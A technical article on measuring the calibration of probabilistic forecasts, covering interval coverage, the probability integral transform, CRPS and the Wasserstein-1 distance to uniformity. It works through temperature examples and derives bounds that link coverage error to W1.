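# Interval Coverage, the Probability Integral Transform and Wasserstein Distance to Uniformity as Measures of Calibration

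## Predictive distributions, calibration and sharpness

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for an unknown number, while a point forecast gives a single value. Weather services issue probabilistic forecasts for temperature and wind, the Bank of England issues them for inflation, and banks use them to track portfolio risk. Calibration is the agreement between these distributions and the outcomes. For example, events that a forecaster puts at 90% should occur about nine times in ten. Analysts often summarise calibration across many forecasts with two figures. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. The Wasserstein-1 distance, or W1, measures how far a set of rescaled outcomes lies from an even spread between 0 and 1.

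### A forecast of tomorrow's temperature

Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's noon temperature with a normal distribution that has a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. This predictive distribution has a cumulative distribution function, F, where F(x) is the predicted probability that the temperature will be at most x, so F(20) = 0.5 and F(23) = 0.84. The inverse of F gives the quantiles. The 5% quantile is 15.1 °C, because the forecaster puts 5% probability on lower temperatures, and the 95% quantile is 24.9 °C. The range between them is the 90% central interval, which leaves equal predicted probability below and above it.

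Weather centres often have no formula for F. They run a numerical model many times from slightly different starting states and treat the resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, as a sample from the predictive distribution.

Now suppose that the temperature reaches 26 °C, outside the interval. The forecaster had put a probability of about 2% on a day that warm or warmer, and days with a 2% chance do occur. For this reason, Thorarinsdottir (2021) tells students in *Forecast evaluation I* that nobody can assess calibration from one forecast and one outcome, and that a long record is needed. Philip Dawid described the test for rain in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). It collects all the days on which the stated probability of rain was close to some value and checks how often it rained. This is harder for temperature because a forecaster may never issue the same distribution twice,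 so there may be no group of similar days to collect.

### Accuracy, calibration and sharpness

Suppose each day's weather pattern in a town determines the mean, m, of the noon temperature. Over a season, m varies around 20 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the actual noon temperature varies around m with a standard deviation of 3 °C. If both variations are normal, noon temperatures over the season have a standard deviation of 5 °C, because 4² + 3² = 5².

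Three forecasters work there. The informed forecaster reads the pattern correctly and issues the true distribution, centred on m with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The overconfident forecaster reads the pattern equally well but issues a standard deviation of 1 °C. The climatological forecaster ignores the pattern and issues the season's overall distribution, 20 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, every day. In the long run their records look like this:

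| Forecaster | Average error of the centre | Outcomes inside the 90% central interval | Width of that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 2.4 °C | 90% | 9.9 °C |
| Overconfident | 2.4 °C | 42% | 3.3 °C |
| Climatological | 4.0 °C | 90% | 16.4 °C |

Accuracy is the closeness of a representative value, here the centre, to the outcome. The informed and overconfident forecasters are equally accurate but differ in calibration. The climatological forecaster is the least accurate of the three, yet perfectly calibrated on this measure. Sharpness is the concentration of the predictive distributions. It depends only on the forecasts, so it can be computed before the outcomes arrive, whereas calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes jointly. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, describe a forecast as calibrated if nobody could tell the observation from a random draw from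 the predictive distribution. Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026), in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, also treat accuracy, calibration and sharpness as separate qualities. They write that AI models for weather and other sciences can be accurate but overconfident, or calibrated but too diffuse to act on.

The usual rule for choosing between forecasters comes from Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), who proposed "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration" in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. In the town, the rule first excludes the overconfident forecaster, whose narrow intervals miss most of the outcomes. It then ranks the informed forecaster above the climatological one, because the informed forecaster's intervals are 40% narrower at the same coverage. *AI and physics-based weather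 forecasting* (2026) still starts its comparison from this rule, using the coverage of central intervals to check calibration and their average width to measure sharpness.

### Why the true distribution gives uniform values

Converting each outcome into a probability gets around the problem of forecasts that never repeat. The probability integral transform (PIT) value of an outcome y is F(y), the predicted probability of a result no larger than y. Under a normal forecast with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, an outcome of 23 °C has a PIT value of 0.84. An outcome of −1 °C in January has the same PIT value under a normal forecast with a mean of −4 °C and the same standard deviation.

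If F is continuous and is the true distribution of the outcome Y, then F(Y) is uniform between 0 and 1. To prove it, fix a probability p between 0 and 1 and let q be the largest temperature with F(q) = p, which exists because F is continuous. Then:

1. F never decreases, so F(Y) ≤ p exactly when Y ≤ q.
2. Hence P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ q).
3. Y has distribution F, so P(Y ≤ q) = F(q) = p.

A variable that falls at or below p with probability p, for every p between 0 and 1, is uniform. The argument holds on each day separately, whatever that day's distribution, so an analyst can pool PIT values from different forecasts and check whether the pool is uniform. A forecaster whose pooled PIT values are uniform is probabilistically calibrated.

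The proof shows that a forecaster who issues the true distribution has uniform PIT values, but the converse is false, since the climatological forecaster has them too. Uniformity also doesn't guarantee that the true distribution is the sharpest forecast available, as a construction by Gneiting and colleagues shows. Suppose that a town alternates between unsettled days, when the true variance is 16, and calm days, when it is 1. Their construction yields a forecaster who issues variances of 10 and 2.5 instead. These forecasts are too narrow on unsettled days and too wide on calm ones, but the errors cancel exactly when the PIT values are pooled. The pooled values are uniform even though the average forecast variance is 6.25 and the average true variance is 8.5. Gneiting and colleagues therefore only conjectured a link between their rule and the true distribution, under stricter forms of calibration.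 They did prove a limited version, in which a forecaster who issues one fixed distribution and has uniform PIT values cannot have a smaller variance than the true distributions have on average.

### Where the check came from

Karl Pearson used the transform in 1933 to test whether a sample came from a particular distribution. Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952) extended it to several variables. His method passes the first variable through its cumulative distribution function, the second through its cumulative distribution function conditional on the first, and so on. The results are uniform and independent of one another. A statistician can then divide the unit cube into equal cells, count the transformed observations in each and apply a chi-square test.

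Rosenblatt used the transform to test samples, and Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, brought it to forecasting as part of his "prequential" approach, a name that combines "predictive" and "sequential". Under this approach, an assessment should depend only on the forecasts a system actually delivered and the outcomes that followed, not on how the system might have behaved on other data. Rosenblatt's chain fits this setting well if each day is treated as the next variable. It follows, as Dawid states in his lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, that if each forecast is the true distribution conditional on everything observed so far, the PIT values are independent and uniform whatever process generates the data. An observer can therefore test the forecasts without knowing the process.

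Economists took up the PIT check after Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, gave a reason to care whether a forecast is exactly right. They showed that no ranking of two wrong forecasts can satisfy every user. Suppose the truth is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two normal forecasts are available, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 and the other with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A user whose decision depends on the mean does better with the first forecast. A user whose decision depends on the average square does better with the second, which implies an average square of 2, compared with 4 for the first forecast and 1 for the truth. Only the true distribution is at least as good as any other forecast for every user, so Diebold and colleagues proposed using PIT values to test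 directly whether forecasts match it.

### Proper scores and the CRPS

A scoring rule takes a different route to evaluation. It attaches a penalty S(F, y) to each pair of forecast and outcome, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins. The rule is proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution G, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than G itself:

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every F, where Y follows G.

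It is strictly proper if no other forecast ties with G. A forecaster who faces a proper score has nothing to gain by issuing a distribution other than the one he or she believes. For real-valued quantities in meteorology the most popular proper score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

In the integral, 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise, so the CRPS adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and a step at the outcome. In the other form, X and X′ are independent draws from F. E|X − y| is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, and the subtracted term, which grows with the spread of F, lowers the score. The score is in the units of the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error.

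On a day with m = 20 °C and an outcome of 23 °C, the informed forecaster's CRPS is 1.8 °C and the overconfident forecaster's is 2.4 °C. If the outcome is 20 °C, the overconfident forecaster scores better, with 0.2 °C against 0.7 °C. Over the season, the averages are 1.69 °C for the informed forecaster, 1.96 °C for the overconfident one and 2.82 °C for the climatological one. The informed forecaster, who issues the true distribution, has the best average, as the true distribution must under a proper score. The overconfident forecaster scores much better than the climatological one, even though the overconfident forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 42% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's contain exactly 90%.

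A decomposition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review makes the reason explicit:

expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the distance between the forecast and the distribution that outcomes follow when that forecast is issued. This is a more demanding comparison than the uniformity of pooled PIT values. Discrimination is the distance between that conditional distribution and the climatological one, and it grows with the information in the forecasts. Uncertainty is the difficulty of the problem and is the same for all forecasters. In the town, uncertainty contributes 2.82 to everyone's CRPS. For the overconfident forecaster, miscalibration adds 0.27, but discrimination subtracts 1.13 because the forecaster knows the weather pattern. Both terms are zero for the climatological forecaster.

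So a forecast can have a good CRPS and poor calibration, or the reverse. In a simulation with 10,000 rounds, Gneiting and colleagues compared a forecaster who issued the true distribution with a climatological one. Both had flat PIT histograms, and their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, but the average CRPS was 0.56 for the first and 0.78 for the second.

Yadav and colleagues found the opposite case in a working system. They replaced the exact attention weights of a weather model with random samples of them. Attention weights set how much each part of the input counts, and sampling them gave a spread of forecasts whose size depends on one setting. When they chose the setting to match the size of the model's past errors, W1 was 0.040 and the CRPS was 153.6. When they chose it to minimise the CRPS, the CRPS fell to 135.4, but W1 rose to 0.093, meaning the PIT values were less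 uniform.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as one would expect from Diebold and colleagues' argument about users with different needs.

### Why people want a number

Diebold and colleagues preferred histograms of PIT values to formal tests of uniformity, arguing that a test that rejects uniformity doesn't show what went wrong. A U shape usually points to distributions that are too narrow, a hump to distributions that are too wide, and a slope to bias. Histograms are still a good choice for one forecaster with a long record.

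PIT histograms are hard to compare when there are many of them. Yadav and colleagues tested six methods on eight regression datasets, which makes 48 histograms, and a global forecast can have one for every point on a map. For global forecasts, Thorarinsdottir suggests mapping two numbers per location, the mean and the standard deviation of the PIT values, which should be 0.5 and about 0.29. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe a reliability index, which adds up the gaps between the height of each bar and the height it would have in a flat histogram.

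Calibration must be expressed as a number, rather than a plot, for an algorithm to optimise it. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) uses the W1 distance of the PIT values from uniformity as a penalty during training. W1 alone does not show the direction of the error, since forecasts that are too narrow and forecasts that are too wide can have the same W1. Coverage provides some of this information, because a 90% interval that contains only 42% of outcomes is too narrow or in the wrong place, so the two are worth reporting together.

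## Computing coverage, the PIT histogram and W1

Suppose a forecaster has issued ten temperature forecasts and the outcomes are in. An analyst works out the PIT value F(y) for each one and sorts the results:

0.02, 0.08, 0.11, 0.30, 0.45, 0.58, 0.77, 0.89, 0.96, 0.99.

With ten forecasts, we can work through every calculation by hand. Ten are far too few to judge calibration, though, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would produce an uneven set of PIT values.

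### Coverage at one level

Empirical coverage is the share of outcomes that land inside their intervals. Because F never decreases, an outcome lies between the 5% and 95% quantiles when its PIT value lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so the analyst can get the coverage of central intervals at any level by counting PIT values:

- The central 50% interval corresponds to PIT values from 0.25 to 0.75. Three of the ten are in that range (0.30, 0.45 and 0.58), so coverage is 30%.
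- The central 80% interval corresponds to 0.10 to 0.90. Six values are in that range, so coverage is 60%.
- The central 90% interval corresponds to 0.05 to 0.95. Seven values are in that range, so coverage is 70%.

Coverage is 20 percentage points too low at all three levels. When forecasts come as samples, the natural interval runs from the smallest sample to the largest. With K samples, its nominal level (the coverage it should have) is (K − 1)/(K + 1), as given in *Statistical post-processing of hydrological forecasts using Bayesian model averaging* (2018). This is because the outcome should be equally likely to land in any of the K + 1 gaps around the samples, and K − 1 of those gaps are inside the range. For 19 samples, the nominal level is 90%.

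Some forecasters publish only a few quantiles, which is enough to compute coverage but not PIT values. *Probabilistic Seasonal Streamflow Forecasting Across California's Snow-Fed Basins through Agentic Discovery* (2026) evaluates 75 such forecasts from the official Bulletin 120, which gives 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. The forecasts cover 15 watersheds over five years. The evaluation counts the outcomes below the 10% quantile and those above the 90% quantile, and the share that remains is the coverage of the 80% interval. The two counts are worth reporting separately. In the ten-value example, two outcomes fell below the 80% interval and two fell above it, which suggests that the forecasts were too narrow. If all four had fallen below, coverage would still be 60%, but it would be more likely that the forecasts were too high.

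### Reading the PIT histogram

To draw a PIT histogram, the analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and counts the PIT values in each. With five bins, the ten values give counts of 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3, which form a weak U shape, where a flat histogram would have 2 in each. With two bins, the counts are 5 and 5, so the histogram's shape depends on the number of bins.

The standard shapes are easier to see in a long record. *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the Python forecast-checking package scores, simulates 10,000 outcomes. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean μ that changes every time. The tutorial plots a 20-bar histogram for each of six forecasters predicting these outcomes. A flat histogram has 5% of outcomes in every bar. The table gives the shares each forecaster should expect in the two outermost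 bars.

| Forecast | Shape | Lowest bar | Highest bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean μ, standard deviation 1 (the truth) | Flat | 5% | 5% |
| Mean μ + 0.3, standard deviation 1 | Slopes down | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Mean μ − 0.3, standard deviation 1 | Slopes up | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| Mean μ, standard deviation 1.3 | Hump | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Mean μ, standard deviation 1/1.3 | U | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation √2 (climatological) | Flat | 5% | 5% |

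If forecasts are too high, outcomes land in the lower part of the predictive distributions, so their PIT values are small and the bars on the left are tall. If forecasts are too narrow, outcomes often land in the tails, and the histogram is U-shaped, with tall bars at both ends. If forecasts are too wide, most outcomes land near the middle and the histogram has a hump there. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) describes coverage as optimistic under a U shape, where the stated level is higher than the true coverage, and pessimistic under a hump, where the stated level is lower.

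Chance makes a PIT histogram uneven even when the forecasts are calibrated. In the tutorial, the bars for the forecaster who issued the true distribution ranged from 4.7% to 5.4%.

The mean and variance of the PIT values quantify these shapes. A mean below 1/2 indicates that forecasts tend to be too high, and a variance above 1/12 (0.083), the value for a uniform distribution, indicates that they are too narrow. The ten values have a mean of 0.515 and a variance of 0.128, so there is little sign of bias and some sign that the forecasts are too narrow.

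A U-shaped histogram can come from forecasts that are wrongly centred, even if none is too narrow. Suppose that a colleague of the town's informed forecaster issues the correct standard deviation of 3 °C but centres the forecast 3 °C too high on half the days and 3 °C too low on the other half. The lowest and highest of 20 bars would then each hold 13% of outcomes, giving a clear U. Correcting the centres would improve these forecasts more than widening them.

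### W1 as an area

Let G(u) be the share of PIT values that are at most u. For n forecasts, G is a staircase that rises by 1/n at each PIT value. Uniform PIT values would follow the diagonal, G(u) = u. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, call the plot of G against the diagonal a PIT reliability diagram. W1 is the area between the two lines:

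W1 = ∫₀¹ |G(u) − u| du.

In the example, three of the ten PIT values are at most 0.2, so G(0.2) = 0.3 and the gap there is 0.1. Only six values are at most 0.75, so G(0.75) = 0.6 and the gap is 0.15 in the other direction. W1 uses the absolute value of the gap, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel.

The Wasserstein distance gets its meaning from moving probability. W1 is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the PIT values to make them uniform. The cheapest way to do this keeps them in order, with the smallest values filling the lowest part of the scale and the largest filling the highest part. This gives a second formula, where Q(t) is the t-quantile of the PIT values:

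W1 = ∫₀¹ |Q(t) − t| dt.

Both formulas give the area between the staircase and the diagonal. The first adds up vertical strips, and the second adds up horizontal ones.

The second formula is convenient for a sorted list z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ zₙ, because Q(t) equals zᵢ throughout the slice from (i − 1)/n to i/n. The calculation has three steps:

1. Assign the i-th smallest PIT value to the i-th slice.
2. Find the average distance between that value and the points of its slice. If the value is outside the slice, this is the distance to the slice's midpoint. If it is inside, at distances a and b from the two ends, the average is n(a² + b²)/2.
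3. Average the results over all n values.

For the smallest value, 0.02, the slice runs from 0 to 0.1, so a = 0.02, b = 0.08 and the average distance is 10 × (0.0004 + 0.0064)/2 = 0.034. The third value, 0.11, lies outside its slice from 0.2 to 0.3, so its average distance is its distance to the midpoint, 0.14. The table also lists two common shortcuts, which compare each value with a single point instead of a slice.

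| i | PIT value | Average distance to slice (exact) | Distance to i/n | Distance to (i − 0.5)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.070 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.140 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.034 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.120 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.140 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
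| 9 | 0.96 | 0.110 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.041 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Mean | | **0.0764** | **0.079** | **0.073** |

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* uses the shortcut with i/n, which is quick to evaluate repeatedly during training and has an error of at most 1/(2n). However, the result changes if the analyst replaces every PIT value z with 1 − z, which is equivalent to measuring temperature downwards instead of upwards. The exact W1 stays at 0.0764, but the shortcut moves from 0.079 to 0.087. The midpoint shortcut gives the same result in both directions. It can only underestimate W1, by at most 1/(4n), because it misses some of the distance when a PIT value lies inside its own slice.

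With 1,000 forecasts, neither error can exceed 0.0005, so the choice of formula makes no practical difference. With ten, it can matter a good deal. The most evenly spread PIT values possible (0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95) have an exact W1 of 0.025, but the midpoint formula gives 0 and the i/n formula gives 0.05.

### The scale of W1

W1 is 0 for uniform PIT values and cannot exceed 0.5. Three extreme cases mark out the scale:

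- If every outcome falls below everything the forecast considered possible, all PIT values are 0. Then G(u) = 1 everywhere, and the area is ∫₀¹ (1 − u) du = 0.5. The result is the same if all PIT values are 1.
- If half the PIT values are 0 and half are 1, G(u) = 0.5 between the ends, and the area consists of two triangles of 0.125 each, which makes 0.25. Unbiased forecasts with almost no spread come close to this.
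- If every PIT value is 0.5, G jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle. The area is again two triangles of 0.125, or 0.25. Forecasts that are centred correctly but enormously wide come close to this.

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) uses W1 to measure the calibration error of the forecast for each input, and describes tolerances of 0.25 or more as trivially bad.

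For a single forecast with PIT value c, W1 = (c² + (1 − c)²)/2. Its minimum is 0.25, which occurs only when the outcome equals the predicted median.

Most real forecasts are somewhere between uniform and these extremes, and normal distributions help to interpret the numbers in between. Suppose that the outcomes are normal and that the forecasts are normal with the right mean, but their standard deviation is s times the true one. Let Z be the outcome's distance from the mean in true standard deviations. The PIT value is Φ(Z/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the true distribution would have given Φ(Z), which is uniform. Both increase with Z, so matching them in order gives W1 as the average of |Φ(Z/s) − Φ(Z)|. Now let V be a second standard normal variable, independent of Z. The average is the probability that the point (Z, V) lies between the lines V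 = Z and V = Z/s. Every direction from the origin is equally likely for such a point, so the probability depends only on the angle between the lines:

W1 = |arctan(s) − π/4| / π.

W1 is 0.017 when the issued standard deviation is 10% too small, 0.102 when it is half the true value, and 0.148 when it is a third of the true value. The last case is that of the overconfident forecaster in the town, who issues 1 °C when the truth is 3 °C. Replacing s with 1/s leaves W1 unchanged, so a forecaster who issued 9 °C would also have a W1 of 0.148.

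If the spread is right but every forecast is biased in the same direction by b true standard deviations, W1 = Φ(b/√2) − 0.5. The two biased forecasters in the scores tutorial, with b = 0.3, have a W1 of 0.084, about twice the 0.041 of the two forecasters whose standard deviations are wrong by a factor of 1.3. A constant bias of one standard deviation gives 0.26, more than any error in spread alone can produce under these assumptions.

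Published values cover much of this range. In the global weather experiment of Yadav and colleagues, five established methods for adding uncertainty to a neural network had W1 values from 0.11 to 0.24, all with U-shaped histograms. Their own method had 0.047. If spread were the only fault and the distributions were normal, a W1 of 0.11 would mean a standard deviation a little under half the right size. The upper end is worse than it looks, because Yadav and colleagues computed W1 from the rank of the outcome among the 19 samples in each forecast. On that scale, W1 is 0.225, rather than 0.25, when every outcome falls outside the samples' range and the misses divide equally between the two sides. SWAG, one of the five methods, which samples a network's weights, had a W1 of 0.2253.

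### The same area under other names

Dheur and Ben Taieb use a family of distances, ∫₀¹ |G(u) − u|ᵖ du, and note that p = 1 gives W1. In practice they average |αⱼ − G(αⱼ)| over M equally spaced levels and call the result the probabilistic calibration error (PCE). It differs from W1 only because it averages over a grid instead of integrating. With the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, the gaps in the example are 0.1 at six levels and 0 at three, so the PCE is 0.067, while W1 is 0.0764. A finer grid brings the PCE closer to W1. Zhao and colleagues use W1 itself and call a forecaster approximately "average calibrated" if the distance is below a chosen tolerance.

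Hydrologists know the same area as the alpha score. The scores package's *API Documentation* gives it in two versions. The default is ∫₀¹ |F(x) − x| dx, where F is the cumulative distribution of the PIT values, so it is identical to W1 and runs from 0 to 0.5. The other is

α = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ |F(x) − x| dx,

which runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect uniformity. The package's developers credit the score to Renard, Kavetski and colleagues' *Understanding predictive uncertainty in hydrologic modeling* (2010). Converting is simple: W1 = (1 − α)/2. The ten values have α = 1 − 2 × 0.0764 = 0.85.

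Anyone comparing alpha scores from different studies should check the formula behind them. *Joint distribution of upstream runoff governs downstream river-discharge prediction uncertainty* (2026) uses

α = 1 − (2/n) Σ |zᵢ − i/(n + 1)|,

which is the second version with yet another set of comparison points. It gives 0.81 for the ten values. At least one R function for hydrologists omits the factor of 2 and compares with i/n, which gives 0.92. These differences have different causes. The effect of the comparison points fades as the record grows, but the missing factor of 2 halves the apparent miscalibration at any sample size.

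### Squared, maximum and other distances

Setting p = 2 in Dheur and Ben Taieb's family gives the Cramér–von Mises distance, ∫₀¹ (G(u) − u)² du. For sorted values it has an exact formula:

∫₀¹ (G(u) − u)² du = 1/(12n²) + (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − (i − 0.5)/n)².

The ten values give 0.0085, far smaller than the W1 of 0.0764 for the same data, because squaring shrinks numbers below 1. Taking the square root gives 0.092, which is on the same scale as W1, but Dheur and Ben Taieb omit the root to match earlier work. A "calibration error" reported without its formula is therefore hard to interpret.

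The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap, max |G(u) − u|. In the example it is 0.19, reached at two points. At u = 0.11 the staircase is 0.19 too high, because three values are at most 0.11. Just below u = 0.89 it is 0.19 too low, because only seven values are smaller.

W1 is always the smallest of the three distances and the largest gap is always the biggest, but the three can differ on which of two records is worse. The second record in the table has 20% of its PIT values at 0 and the rest spread evenly from 0 to 1. The third has uniform PIT values, except that those that would lie between 0.4 and 0.6 are all at 0.4.

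| PIT values | W1 | Root of squared version | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten values | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.19 |
| 20% at 0, the rest even | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.20 |
| Values from 0.4 to 0.6 all at 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.20 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.250 | 0.289 | 0.50 |
| All at 0 | 0.500 | 0.577 | 1.00 |

The second and third records have the same largest gap, but W1 is five times larger for the second. That seems right for most purposes, because a fifth of outcomes in the second record were lower than any value the forecasts allowed, while a fifth of PIT values in the third are slightly misplaced near the median. The largest gap is more useful to someone who wants a limit on the error at every quantile, which W1 cannot provide because it is an average. The squared version lies between the two because it gives extra weight to large gaps without depending on a single point.

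*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* reports qualitatively similar results when the training penalty replaces W1 with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance or with Wasserstein-2, which is based on the squares of the distances moved. The study uses W1 for its main results because the Wasserstein distances penalise errors more evenly across the PIT scale and are quick to compute from sorted values. It also cites Wilks (2018), who found that Wasserstein-2 often gives a more powerful test of calibration than W1, so Wasserstein-2 may be the better choice for detecting miscalibration in a short record.

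Measures based on histogram bars do not depend on the order of the bars. The reliability index is the sum of the absolute differences between each bar's share of the values and the share it would have in a flat histogram. For the five bars of the example, with counts of 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3, the index is 0.4. It is also 0.4 if the counts are rearranged as 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, although the bars then form a slope, which is a sign of bias. If the values are spread evenly within each bar, W1 is 0.04 for the first arrangement and 0.12 for the second.

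Another alternative is to average the error in coverage. *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) does this for three-dimensional errors in models of how atoms interact. It converts each error into a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the distance from the prediction, so the share of numbers below p is the coverage of a region with nominal level p. It then averages the absolute difference between coverage and p over a grid of levels. For a single quantity, the corresponding calculation uses central intervals. The ten values give an average coverage error of 0.148 over all levels from 0 to 1, nearly twice their W1, because in this record the errors at both ends of a central interval reduce its coverage.

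## How coverage and W1 are related, and where they disagree

The ten PIT values in the worked example have an average coverage error of 0.148, almost twice their W1 of 0.0764. The two numbers are related because coverage and W1 both come from the curve G(u), the share of PIT values that are at most u. A small W1 therefore limits how wrong coverage can be. The limit is strict for the average error and weak for the error at any one level. Good coverage doesn't limit W1 in the same way, because forecasts can have perfect coverage and a large W1.

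### Coverage as a difference between two heights

The central interval at level b runs from the (1 − b)/2 quantile of the forecast to the (1 + b)/2 quantile. If the predictive distributions are continuous, an outcome lies inside the interval exactly when its PIT value lies between those two levels, so coverage is

C(b) = G((1 + b)/2) − G((1 − b)/2).

For the 90% interval, coverage is G(0.95) − G(0.05). For the ten values, this gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, the same 70% as before. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* proves the identity and adds a correction for distributions with jumps, where an outcome can fall exactly on an endpoint.

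Now let D(u) = G(u) − u be the signed gap between the curve and the diagonal. The coverage error is

C(b) − b = D((1 + b)/2) − D((1 − b)/2).

Coverage subtracts the gap at one point from the gap at its mirror image on the other side of 0.5. W1 adds up the sizes of all the gaps. If the gaps at two mirrored points are equal, they cancel in coverage but both count towards W1.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) folds the PIT scale at its midpoint by replacing each PIT value u with v = |2u − 1|. An outcome lies inside the central interval at level b exactly when v ≤ b, so the coverage curve is the cumulative distribution of the folded values. But PIT values of 0.03 and 0.97 both fold to 0.94, so central coverage cannot show whether an outcome was surprisingly low or high.

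### The average error is at most twice W1

The first bound takes four steps:

1. At each level, |C(b) − b| ≤ |D((1 + b)/2)| + |D((1 − b)/2)|.
2. As b goes from 0 to 1, the point (1 + b)/2 goes from 0.5 to 1, covering half the distance. Averaged over b, the first term is therefore twice the area between G and the diagonal to the right of 0.5.
3. In the same way, the second term averages to twice the area to the left of 0.5.
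4. The two areas add up to W1, so

∫₀¹ |C(b) − b| db ≤ 2 W1.

The factor of 2 comes from folding. W1 is the average distance that the PIT values have to move to become uniform, and folding at most doubles the distance between any two values. The folded values therefore have to move at most twice as far on average, and this average distance is the average coverage error.

The two sides are equal when the gaps at mirrored points have opposite signs at every level, as happens when a symmetric forecast has the right centre and the wrong spread. The ten values come close to equality, at 0.148 against a limit of 0.153.

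*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* proves a similar result, in which the average coverage error is at most twice the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. W1 is never larger than that distance, so the W1 bound is at least as tight, and for the ten values it is much tighter (0.153 against 0.38). However, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance also bounds the error of each individual interval. It is the largest gap between the PIT and uniform distribution functions, so no interval's coverage can be wrong by more than twice that distance.

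### The error at one level can be much larger

W1 guarantees only that the gap between the curve and the diagonal is at most √(2 W1) at any point. Suppose the curve is above the diagonal by h at some point u. Since G never decreases, it stays at least that high to the right of u, and the diagonal doesn't reach that height until u + h. The space between them therefore contains a triangle with base and height h, so W1 is at least h²/2 and h is at most √(2 W1). If the curve is below the diagonal, the triangle lies to the left of u and the bound is the same. Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, proves the more general bound √(2C W1) for any reference distribution whose density never exceeds a constant C. For the uniform distribution, C = 1.

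A central interval has two ends. Suppose coverage is too low because the curve is too high by h₁ at the lower end and too low by h₂ at the upper end. There is then one triangle to the right of the lower end, where the curve is above the diagonal, and another to the left of the upper end, where it is below. The triangles can't overlap, so

W1 ≥ (h₁² + h₂²)/2 ≥ (h₁ + h₂)²/4.

The coverage error is h₁ + h₂, which gives

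|C(b) − b| ≤ 2√W1.

If coverage is too high, the triangles point outwards and the same inequality holds. If the gaps at the two ends have the same sign, they partly cancel, and the error is at most √(2 W1).

For W1 = 0.01 the bound allows an error of 20 percentage points, and some sets of PIT values reach it. For example, if uniform values between 0.05 and 0.15 are moved to just below 0.05, and those between 0.85 and 0.95 to just above 0.95, a fifth of the values move by an average of 0.05. W1 is then 0.01, but the 90% interval covers only 70% of outcomes. To guarantee an error of at most 5 points at every coverage level, W1 must be no more than 0.000625, and for 1 point it must be no more than 0.000025. Even the most evenly spread PIT values from n forecasts have a W1 of 1/(4n), so establishing the 1-point guarantee takes at least 10,000 forecasts.

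Real forecasts rarely produce PIT values concentrated in exactly the places that make the coverage error largest for a given W1. If a normal forecast has the right centre and a standard deviation 6% too small, W1 is also 0.01, but the coverage error peaks at about 3 points, near the 68% level. Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, note that the square-root bound is typically loose. In the central limit theorem, for instance, the bound gives a rate of n^(−1/4) for the largest gap, but the true rate is n^(−1/2). A W1 of 0.01 therefore usually comes with modest coverage errors, but the curve is needed to confirm this. Dheur and Ben Taieb plot PIT reliability diagrams for this reason, since their single error figure cannot show the errors at individual quantile levels.

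If someone publishes coverage at only one level, the bound also implies that W1 is at least a quarter of the squared coverage error. For the overconfident forecaster in the town, whose 90% intervals cover 42% of outcomes, W1 must be at least 0.058. Its actual value is 0.148.

### A different Wasserstein bound on coverage

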